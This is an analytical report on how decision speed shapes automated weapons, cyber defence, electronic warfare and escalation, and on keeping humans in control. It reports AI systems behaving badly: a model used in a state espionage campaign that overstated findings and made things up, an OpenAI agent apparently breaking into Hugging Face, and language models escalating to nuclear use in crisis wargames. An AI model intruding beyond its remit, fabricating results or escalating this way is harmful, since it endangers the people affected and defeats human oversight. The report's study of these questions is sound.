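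It is less clear what the officers could do with those seconds. While the engines burn, nobody can be sure where the missile will land, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead. Planners can use the announced place and time of a space launch to exclude it in advance, but an enemy could announce a launch as cover for an attack. Shooting down another country's satellite launcher or test missile by mistake could start a war, though it would be less terrible than launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm.

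The president's order does not specify who would approve a shot or whether anyone would have to. The local-defence exemption in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would be awkward to apply to satellites defending a continent.

### Where automatic fire is defensible

The case for automatic fire is strongest for Phalanx on a warship in open water. It covers a small area, almost nothing harmless flies towards a ship at wave height and 300 m/s, and the crew could lose the ship by holding fire. Even there, the system can fire at decoys. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallized strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

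The Vincennes was in close to the worst place for telling airliners from fighters. According to the US Department of Defense, 18 commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, and fighters shared a runway with airliners. Naval weapons could often react more quickly than sensors could evaluate a target, the investigators remarked, and a faster weapon would have widened that gap.

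A defensive purpose is a weak safeguard by itself, because being under attack gives a crew good reason not to wait but doesn't help it tell a jet from a missile. Rogers fired to protect two ships, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Centcom's investigators concluded the Patriot crew had also acted in self-defence.

Tight criteria for automatic fire are more useful. A rule that allowed it only at objects below 100 m would have excluded both the airliner, at 13,500 feet, and the Tornado, at almost 18,000. It would also prevent automatic fire at missiles that dive from a height. A commander who needs automatic defence against those missiles has to protect friendly aircraft in other ways, such as routing them around the batteries. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting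 the Tornado with a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

Permission to fire automatically should lapse when these conditions change, for example when a strike force returns or an airport reopens. A battery that has lost its data link or lacks the current IFF codes should not fire automatically at anything that could be an aircraft. Its crew should also look for a second source to confirm the target's identity before approving such a shot themselves. If the threat is a real anti-radiation missile, the crew may lose their radar and possibly their lives because of that delay, which is a strong reason not to send a battery into action before its communications equipment arrives.

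## Seconds to microseconds: cyber operations and electronic warfare

Only the fastest part of cyber conflict runs at the "machine speed" that writers often attribute to it. A filter can inspect a message in about a microsecond, and Walsh and colleagues extended the top of their scale that far to cover this kind of process. But the people who sent the message may have prepared for months, and the flaw they are using may have gone unrepaired for weeks.

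| Activity | Time it takes | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an operation | Weeks to months, sometimes years | Whom to target, what to do there, whether to go ahead |
| Patching (repairing) a known flaw | Days when urgent, often weeks in practice | Which machines come first and when to take them offline |
| An intruder's spread from the first machine | Minutes, sometimes seconds | Whether to cut off part of the network, if the alarm comes early |
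| Filtering traffic | Microseconds | Only the rules, beforehand |

Before an operation, a team has to choose a target, learn how its network fits together, find a way in and work out what else would fail if the attack succeeded. *Zero Day Clock* (jericho, 2026), a blog post by someone who works on a commercial database of flaws, says the most powerful exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) could historically take weeks to write. An intruder may then wait for years. Value Chain Risk Institute's *AttackClock*, citing a US government advisory, puts the wait at five years or more for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that US agencies believe was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. A government with such access has plenty of time to decide whether to use it, even if the order would take effect in seconds.

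Network traffic moves too fast for people to deliberate over individual packets. On a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes passes in 1.2 microseconds. About 190,000 more pass in the 231 milliseconds that an adult needs to press a button.

### An intruder in the network

Between these extremes, a person sometimes has time to act. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to another machine after getting into a network, an interval it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

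Suppose an alarm takes eight minutes to appear and four more to reach an analyst, and disconnecting the machine takes one. If the intruder moves on after 29 minutes, the average, the analyst has 16 minutes to decide, enough to read the logs and call the machine's owner. The fastest intruder moves on long before the alarm appears. A few slow intrusions probably raise the average, so a plan built around 29 minutes would fail more often than expected.

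These figures are for criminals, who want to be paid quickly. A state intruder who hopes to stay in a network for five years has good reason to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also gain time by dividing a network into sections that need separate passwords, just as detecting a missile earlier gives more time to respond.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The time available for patching depends on how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public. The best-known measure is the Zero Day Clock, a website started by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Its median time to exploitation was 771 days for flaws from 2018 and 84 days for those from 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* covers the more recent fall and includes a forecast of one minute. StackHawk (2026) reports that the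 mean has since fallen below zero because attackers used so many flaws before the official notice.

The method appears on Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. The site subtracts the date the US national vulnerability database published a flaw from the date of the first confirmed attack. It drops the highest and lowest 5% of values before calculating the mean. It covers only flaws with a confirmed attack, which number about 3,500, or 1.5% of those published since 2018. It therefore cannot show how soon attackers use a typical flaw, since there is no evidence that they ever use most flaws.

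Attacks in recent years also look faster than they are, as the site acknowledges. Suppose attackers will eventually use 100 of the flaws published each year, 40 within a week and the other 60 at a steady rate over three years. The true median time from publication to attack is six months. Someone who looks six months after publication sees only 50 attacks, 40 of which came within a week, and gets a median of less than a week, even though attackers have not become faster.

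The figures for the early years probably have the opposite error and make the delay look too long. jericho points out that almost nobody systematically tracked attacks on particular flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw that year but nobody recorded the attack until 2021, the delay looks like three years. Both errors make the fall look steeper. jericho thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but works on a rival database and has not seen the Clock's raw data.

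The data cannot support a forecast of one minute. Zero Day Clock originally made its predictions by fitting an exponential curve to the yearly medians, and a falling exponential gives a smaller number every year. The two main sources record only the day of an attack, which is too coarse to distinguish a minute from an hour. A mean near zero can also come from averaging negative and positive times. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its publication and another 30 days after, the mean is zero even though neither attack came within a minute of publication.

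VulnCheck, whose two databases supply 93% of the Clock's attack dates, reports a very different figure. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of an attack appeared, so its median includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using, some more than four years old. The fall to 80 days may partly reflect a 45% rise in published flaws, which gives attackers more new ones to choose from. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in each of the two previous years.

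Those data stop in June. In August, Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker knows of them), compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives a longer series from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, in which the typical time from patch to attack also fell, from 63 days in 2018–19 to an estimated minus seven in 2025, meaning that the attack came before the patch. The time has clearly shrunk, but the Clock's starting point of 771 days is 12 times Mandiant's, so the size of the fall is unknown.

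Other Google figures cited by StackHawk are more useful for deciding how fast to patch. Of the flaws that attackers used after a patch came out, 12% were attacked within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Serious flaws in web software took an average of 55 days to repair in 2025, according to data quoted by xm4ch1ne. A repair that took that long would come too late for more than half of the flaws in Google's figures.

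In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber agency, ordered federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws first, which VulnCheck says can mean within three days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the order covers civilian agencies. Armed forces have an extra difficulty because a ship in the middle of an operation may be unable to restart its computers. Its captain usually has time to consider properly whether to disconnect the vulnerable machine until the operation ends or accept the risk.

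### Intrusions run by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take.

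These approvals took the attackers little time. In one example from the report, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Even if the shortest AI run had the longest review, removing the operator would have saved 10 of the 70 minutes, or 14%. This assumes that the operator was at the desk, since a request that arrives at midnight may wait until morning. The attackers also needed the checks, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

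A year later, attackers used a system that ran without human checks or direction. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it turned newly published patches into attacks on computers that had not installed them. Otto writes that the operators spoke Russian and seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. In this report's terms, attackers went from approval before action to full automation in 14 months.

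It is less clear how well the system worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not give the number of victims or show that the stolen data on the server had been obtained with an AI-written exploit. Google also has a commercial interest in the warning, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's own AI defences.

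Other cases from 2026 show the same trend. One criminal used AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. In August an attacker, probably helped by AI, hit hundreds of organizations through flaws in print-server software. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says the campaign began four days after the flaws became public, and that the attacker went from a first foothold to control of a network within minutes. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case that was still under investigation in September. Otto mentions a summer incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the software platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets.

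Most of this activity uses existing methods at greater speed. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told Matthews (2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*) that attackers still mostly exploit known vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed. The automated tools are also easy to detect, so they suit thieves better than an army that wants to stay hidden until a war. None of these cases is a military operation, and armed forces publish very little about their own cyber operations.

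### Automatic defence

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two contests for software that repairs software. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven programs looked for flaws in software, patched their own copies and attacked one another's without human help. The scoring multiplied security by availability, so a patch that stopped a program from working earned almost no points. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a hacking contest against human teams and came last. The 2016 software also ran on a stripped-down operating system made for the event, so success there was weak evidence that the same methods would work on ordinary computers.

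The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs with flaws planted in them, and the seven finalists could use language models. They did not attack one another. Together their systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

Companies now use AI to find and fix software flaws outside contests. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, though VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Two researchers quoted by Zero Day Clock reported 15 critical flaws to eight suppliers, which patched only one.

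### False alarms and what to automate

An automatic defence will sometimes act against its own side. For example, a filter might examine a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it blocks about 1,000 of them. Even if it catches all ten attacks, 99% of what it blocks is harmless. Spending five minutes checking each block would take 84 hours a day, which is more than ten analysts could do in eight-hour shifts.

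The harm from 1,000 mistakes depends on what each block does. Most users will not notice if each one delays a connection for a minute, but if each one shuts down a server for an hour, the effect is the same as keeping 42 servers permanently switched off. Software can therefore act alone when its response is narrow and easy to reverse, but should need approval before it disables a service or enters someone else's network.

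| Response | If it is a mistake | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address for ten minutes | The sender tries again | Full automation under advance authorization |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person stops work for a while | Supervised automation |
| Patch an important server | The server may fail | Approval after a test |
| Shut down a supply system | Units cannot order ammunition | Approval before action |
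| Disable a computer outside the network | A stranger, perhaps in a neutral country, suffers the damage | Approval by a senior authority |

The same command can have a limited effect on one machine and a disastrous effect on another. Isolating a clerk's laptop is harmless, but isolating the computer that links a Patriot battery to its headquarters recreates the conditions in which a crew shot down the Tornado. Officers should list such machines beforehand and exempt them.

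They should also cap the number of machines the software can isolate without human approval, for example at 20 an hour. An enemy who learns the rules can fake an attack from a friendly unit so that the software cuts that unit off. A cap limits the damage from this trick, and from two automated systems that keep reacting to each other.

### Whether a human gate is a handicap

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues for removing people from some cyber decisions. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An enemy who lets the machine decide will be faster by orders of magnitude. Mistakes in cyber defence also rarely endanger lives directly on the scale of a missile strike. The article also questions the value of human review, since a reviewer who repeats the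 AI's work uses up the time it saved and one who does not may add nothing.

That dilemma is too simple, because checking work often takes much less effort than doing it. An engineer who neither found the flaw nor wrote the patch can run the patched program to see whether it still works. The article also takes its speed figures, including the one-minute forecast, from the Zero Day Clock.

Its main example is a person reviewing patches written by AI. At present an hour of review is less than 0.1% of the 55 days that a serious repair takes, so removing the reviewer would hardly help. The argument will get stronger as the other steps speed up. If software could write and install a patch in 15 minutes, an hour's review would be 80% of the total time. Even then, the software could block the attack temporarily while the reviewer tested the patch. Skipping the test carries its own risk. In July 2024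 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved.

The stronger reply concerns intent and side effects. In the first seconds, software can detect what an intruder has done but not why. The same access can be used to steal files or prepare sabotage, and a government would respond to those very differently. The computer that sends an attack also usually doesn't belong to the attacker. Value Chain Risk Institute lists 260,000 devices used by Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group, before US agencies disrupted the network in 2024. A counterattack on one of them might disable a family's router in an allied country. Finding out who owns a machine and what depends on it can take several phone calls.

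The slowness of human decisions is a real handicap in blocking attacks inside one's own network, where the intruder's motive hardly matters because spies and thieves both have to be stopped. It is a poor argument for automatic counterattacks, because retaliation can usually wait until the next day once the intruder is out.

### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio signals, including radar signals. An enemy's signal can change thousands of times before a person can react. A jammer has to detect the signal, measure it, recognize the source, choose a reply and transmit it.

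A radar sends a pulse and measures distance by how long the echo takes to return. If a jammer on an aircraft sends back a copy of the pulse ten microseconds late, the radar shows a false aircraft 1.5 km behind the real one. To cover the real echo, the jammer has to start replying while the pulse is still arriving, and a pulse may last only a few microseconds. If the pulse pattern is predictable, the jammer can start early, so radar designers change the frequency from one pulse to the next.

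Radios do something similar by hopping between frequencies. The US Army's SINCGARS radio hops about 100 times a second, or once every ten milliseconds. Link 16, the data link that NATO aircraft use, hops about 77,000 times a second, or once every 13 microseconds. In the time a person takes to press a button, SINCGARS hops 23 times and Link 16 hops nearly 18,000 times.

Jamming can arrive too late even if the jammer's computer reacts instantly. If the path from the radio to the jammer and on to the receiver is 30 km longer than the direct path, the signal takes an extra 100 microseconds to travel it at the speed of light. That delay is 1% of a SINCGARS hop, but Link 16 changes frequency seven times before the jamming arrives. Against Link 16, the jammer can only spread its power over all 51 frequencies, which needs no fast reaction but puts about 2% of the power on each.

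People therefore decide before the mission what to protect, where and when to jam, how much power to use and which frequencies to leave alone. US forces keep a restricted list that covers distress channels, their own important radios and enemy radios that intelligence staff want to keep hearing. That last category takes judgement, since jamming an enemy radio stops the enemy from using it but also stops intelligence staff from learning from it. Staffs can spend hours on such questions, and the signal alone doesn't give a jammer the information needed to answer them.

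The jammer can take its replies from a stored library or learn them. To build a library, engineers record the signals of known radars and test a reply to each. The jammer can look up a reply quickly, and officers know what it will transmit. But an enemy can keep a signal secret until a war starts, and engineers then have to record it, devise a reply and load it onto every aircraft, which can take weeks or longer. In 2012 DARPA began the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to develop replies to unfamiliar radars during flight.

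A jammer can send a chosen reply to a radar in microseconds, but learning which reply works takes longer. If it has 40 possible replies and needs 50 milliseconds to measure the effect of each, trying them all takes two seconds, which is quick enough against a missile 20 seconds away. Because the jammer has no access to the enemy's screen, it has to infer success from what the radar does next, and a clever operator can pretend to have lost the target.

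Nobody can check learned replies before use, which is the weakness RAND's experts worried about. A sensible compromise is to use the stored reply when the jammer recognizes the radar and otherwise let it choose among tested replies, within the limits on frequency and power. Engineers should examine anything the jammer learns before copying it to other aircraft, because software that shares lessons overnight could spread a dangerous mistake from one aircraft to the whole squadron.

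## When both sides decide faster

An artillery crew that has just fired must drive off before the enemy fires back, so the enemy's speed sets the crew's deadline. Suppose the enemy's radar takes 30 seconds to locate the gun, an officer takes 90 seconds to approve return fire, and the shells take 40 seconds to land. The crew has 160 seconds to leave. If software approves the return fire instantly, the crew has 70 seconds. If the crew's own army then automates approval too, the enemy's gunners also have 70 seconds. Neither side has gained an advantage, and both have lost the officer's check on what they are shooting at.

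A quick human check may make no difference to the outcome of an artillery duel. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a strike, the enemy crew has 90 seconds to leave instead of 70, which matters only if it leaves between the 70th and the 90th second. An army that keeps the officer will hit just as many guns if the crews need three minutes to pack up, but none if they leave after 80 seconds.

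### The case for speed

Boyd's argument for relative tempo applies to more than single duels. If one side completes a decision cycle in 10 minutes and the other needs 30, the faster side has changed the situation three times by the time the slower side's first order takes effect. The slower side is therefore always responding to an outdated situation.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, popularized the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which machines make nearly all the decisions and the delay between seeing and acting almost disappears. Lacey (2026) takes the idea furthest in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicting that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on it as supervisors, will lose. The prediction depends on AI that can do every cognitive task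 as well as people, which Lacey expects by 2035.

Lacey's evidence is about targeting. Maven made targeting five times as fast, Claude made it ten times faster again, and US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the number of targets struck on the first day, so something other than the speed of choosing targets probably limited the number of strikes later. The campaign also didn't test Lacey's claim, because a test would need an automated army to fight an equally strong one that kept people in charge.

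In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) also expects the speed of decisions to be decisive, but wants human authority to vary with the tempo and the risk of escalation. People would approve the steps that commit a country to a wider war, supervise faster actions, and set the aims and thresholds throughout.

### Crises that outrun leaders

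In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two drone swarms close together during a political crisis. Each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, or that side may lose its swarm. A glint of sunlight, a sudden turn or a malfunction could trigger a reaction. The two armies cannot test beforehand how their swarms would interact, because neither will share its software with the other.

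In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. This can happen even when both programs work as intended. If one always charges 27% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 0.2% less than the first, each round raises both prices by about 27%, and a $100 book costs more than $22 million after 52 rounds.

Military responses could grow in the same way. If each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it received, the violence is 38 times greater after ten exchanges in which each side responds once. Leaders have ten days to stop this if an exchange takes a day, but only ten seconds if it takes a second. Speed therefore makes a rule of answering with more force more dangerous, because it leaves no time to change the rule. If each side instead answers with 20% less force, the fighting falls to about 1% of its starting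 level in the same ten seconds.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls such a runaway exchange a "flash war". A flash war requires forces that can reach each other quickly. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes 28 minutes to cross 500 km, however fast its owner decided to launch it. Drones 300 m apart, flying at 30 m/s, can collide within ten seconds, and cyber weapons need far less time.

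Over time, leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours might adopt launch on warning or let subordinates order a nuclear launch, according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat, leaders dislike giving up control, and software that recognizes an attack sooner could give them more time. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim either way.

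### What haste does to Boyd's model

White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that the rush for speed is dismantling the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the model that made speed attractive. Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, then adds forecasts of the enemy's moves. Finally, any forecast above a set confidence score triggers the action, which turns the loop into a straight line from prediction to action. Such software may predict what an enemy will do without explaining why, so an enemy who learns what triggers it can use false signs to provoke a reaction.

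Orientation is also where commanders discover that they have misunderstood the situation. One reader replied to White that orientation in Boyd's fuller diagram is more than the second of four steps, because it also shapes what people look for and which oddities they notice. A better display speeds up observation but may leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) likewise describes decision advantage as acting more skilfully as well as faster.

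An article in Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, proposes a cycle that starts with a prediction and an action, after which people search for signs that the prediction was wrong. The fault in White's straight line is that it lacks this search, not that it uses prediction. The objection matters a great deal for software that forecasts whether a rival is about to start a war, but less for a gun like Phalanx, which has five seconds to act and a narrow task that people defined beforehand.

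### Engagements and wars

Speed clearly wins some engagements, but the evidence that it wins wars is thin and consists largely of cases picked because the faster side won. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, then used similar methods against the Soviet Union and lost the war. US forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and were still fighting in Iraq years later. In December 2026, nine months after the opening strikes of Epic Fury, Iran was still attacking with drones and missiles near the Strait of Hormuz. A slower attacker might have done worse, so these cases don't show that speed was useless. But a handful of campaigns is too few to separate the effect of quick decisions from that of surprise, numbers or fuel.

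A Department of Defense simulation of amphibious warfare (2014) suggests that software may not address the cause of delay. The United States and Japan moved more slowly than China because they were bargaining over different aims, while China carried out plans it had already made. Misjudgement caused the escalation. China avoided hitting American forces but did not realize that its other attacks were enough to bring the United States in. The United States then crossed China's red line by striking the Chinese mainland. A faster staff with the same mistaken beliefs would have crossed that line sooner.

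Speed is most likely to decide a war when a first strike can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Otherwise, the slower side can absorb the strike and keep fighting.

### Whether rivals will hold back

Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he said it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to delegate.

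The Cipher Brief states that adversaries are already moving to machine speed faster than the United States, but its figures measure how quickly hackers exploit software flaws, not what rival armies have automated. White's examples of weapons that act on a prediction are Aegis, Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and drones in Ukraine that steer themselves into a target under heavy jamming. These weapons have narrow tasks and very little time to act, so they are poor evidence that China or Russia has removed people from wider decisions. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would be a more worrying example, though Horowitz notes disagreement about how close it is to deployment.

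A country whose rival has automated may still be better off not automating. Suppose one crisis in ten ends in a war that somebody chose, automating raises the country's chance of winning that war by 20 percentage points, and victory is worth 100 units. Automation then gains the country an average of 2 units per crisis. If an accidental war is a loss of 1,000 units, automation is a mistake if it causes one in more than 1 in 500 crises. Nobody knows how often it would, so the calculation doesn't support either side of the debate.

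Restraint is hard to verify because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical. They may differ only in one software setting, which an army could change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer nevertheless favour a ban, enforced with sealed recorders that log what each weapon's sensors detected and what its operator ordered. If one country suspected another of cheating, an international body could ask for the encrypted records. That might deter cheating over the years, but it would do little to help a commander who must quickly judge whether an opposing swarm needs human approval to attack.

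### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual evidence that competing automated systems can run out of control comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss, which White puts at roughly a trillion dollars.

US regulators later reported that an investment fund's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly passed them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in those futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise.

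People still dispute how much the fund's program mattered. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, which misled other traders' software. Those orders resemble the false signals White fears.

No official stepped in during those five seconds, though the crash is often used to argue for keeping people in the loop. The exchange had written the rule in advance, could see every order, and could stop all the traders at once. No comparable body oversees a war. Altmann and Sauer, who cite the crash to support their warning about swarms, note that international politics has no authority above states to enforce common rules.

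Other differences make war harder to stop. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that day, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Traders had a reason to return because the companies were worth about as much as they had been at midday, whereas an army that is winning has a reason to ignore a pause. Regulators keep learning from small crashes, which Altmann and Sauer say happen daily, while armies have almost no record of automated forces fighting each other.

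### RAND's thinking machines

RAND researchers wargamed such a crisis for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as quickly.

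Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines in the game escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead, people died in the game, and after the first deaths "it was a different game".

Players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were. This is dangerous because the signal works only if the rival can see the setting, and then both sides have less time to decide. According to the study, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

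A single wargame with one scenario can reveal a route to war that planners had missed, but not how likely that route is. The machines in the game also behave as its designers and players assume real machines would.

### Language models in crisis games

Language models let researchers repeat a wargame hundreds of times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which a new weapon in automatic mode misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. The models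 in both studies are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing among 30 options from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a move with a harsher one to simulate an accident. No model chose a concession. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

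Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without one that it lost all four against the other models, but when there was a deadline it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. The deadline limited how many turns the model had left to win, but not how long it could think. The results therefore don't prove that a model becomes reckless when it must decide quickly, as a commander must with ten seconds to judge a radar track. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

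League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, at first got almost the opposite result from Payne. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute that avoided war, and avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when that country got the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

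Jensen and colleagues' own study is much larger. They asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country being advised, and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

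Part of the apparent conflict with Payne's results comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 20 turns will use them at least once in about a third of its games.

The inconsistency of the advice may matter more to a staff than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect those countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more consistent.

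These experiments can expose a weakness in a model before a staff relies on it and show what changes its advice. Running them more times makes the results more precise, but no more accurate about real leaders. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. None of the three 2026 studies tests speed directly, because none gives one side less time to think than the other. A more useful experiment would give officers a model's advice and either 30 seconds or 30 minutes to act on it.

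### Getting time back

Governments can recover some time by agreement with a rival and some by changing their own forces.

| Measure | How it gains time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders can ask whether an attack was a mistake | A call takes minutes, and the answer may be a lie |
| Agreement on incidents | Both sides have a routine for reporting accidents | It works best in peacetime |
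| Distance between forces | Every weapon has further to fly | One side may need to be close |
| Cap on automatic fire | Software stops after a set number of shots and asks | An enemy can use up the cap with decoys |
| No automatic retaliation | Defences stop incoming weapons, and people decide whether to strike back | The attacker may fire again first |
| Better-protected forces | Commanders can wait and still reply | Shelters and spare bases are expensive |

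Moscow and Washington set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders had hours or days to decide. A two-minute call is too slow to interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts ten seconds, so the weapons have to stop by themselves before leaders can talk. Opposing armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can impose a pause on everyone, so each has to build one into its own software. White suggests making restraint the default under uncertainty. In an unclear crisis, software would need near-certainty before acting, with a lower threshold for urgent defence.

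Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy and tell each other about accidents. The main difficulty is convincing a rival that a software failure caused an incident.

Distance is easier to verify than autonomy, because radar and satellites can show where a force is but not how its software is configured. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, keeping two swarms 10 km apart instead of 300 m gives their commanders more than five minutes, enough to ask what the other side is doing. Altmann and Sauer consider a related agreement that would restrict encounters between swarms and put nuclear weapons off limits to them. They doubt that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of capability.

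A state can protect its forces without an agreement with the other side. Horowitz expects nuclear states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their weapons would survive a first strike. The same reasoning applies to an air force. If a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the aircraft on one crowded base, the commander has good reason to launch them at the first alarm. If moving them into shelters on several bases would cut the loss to 20%, the commander can wait for a second radar to confirm the alarm.

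## Testing whether people are in control

Time to review a target helps only if the officer uses it. An officer who has ten minutes can approve the target in three seconds, and the record will show a human approval either way.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn and other witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Military Times reports. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), also lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Pentagon.

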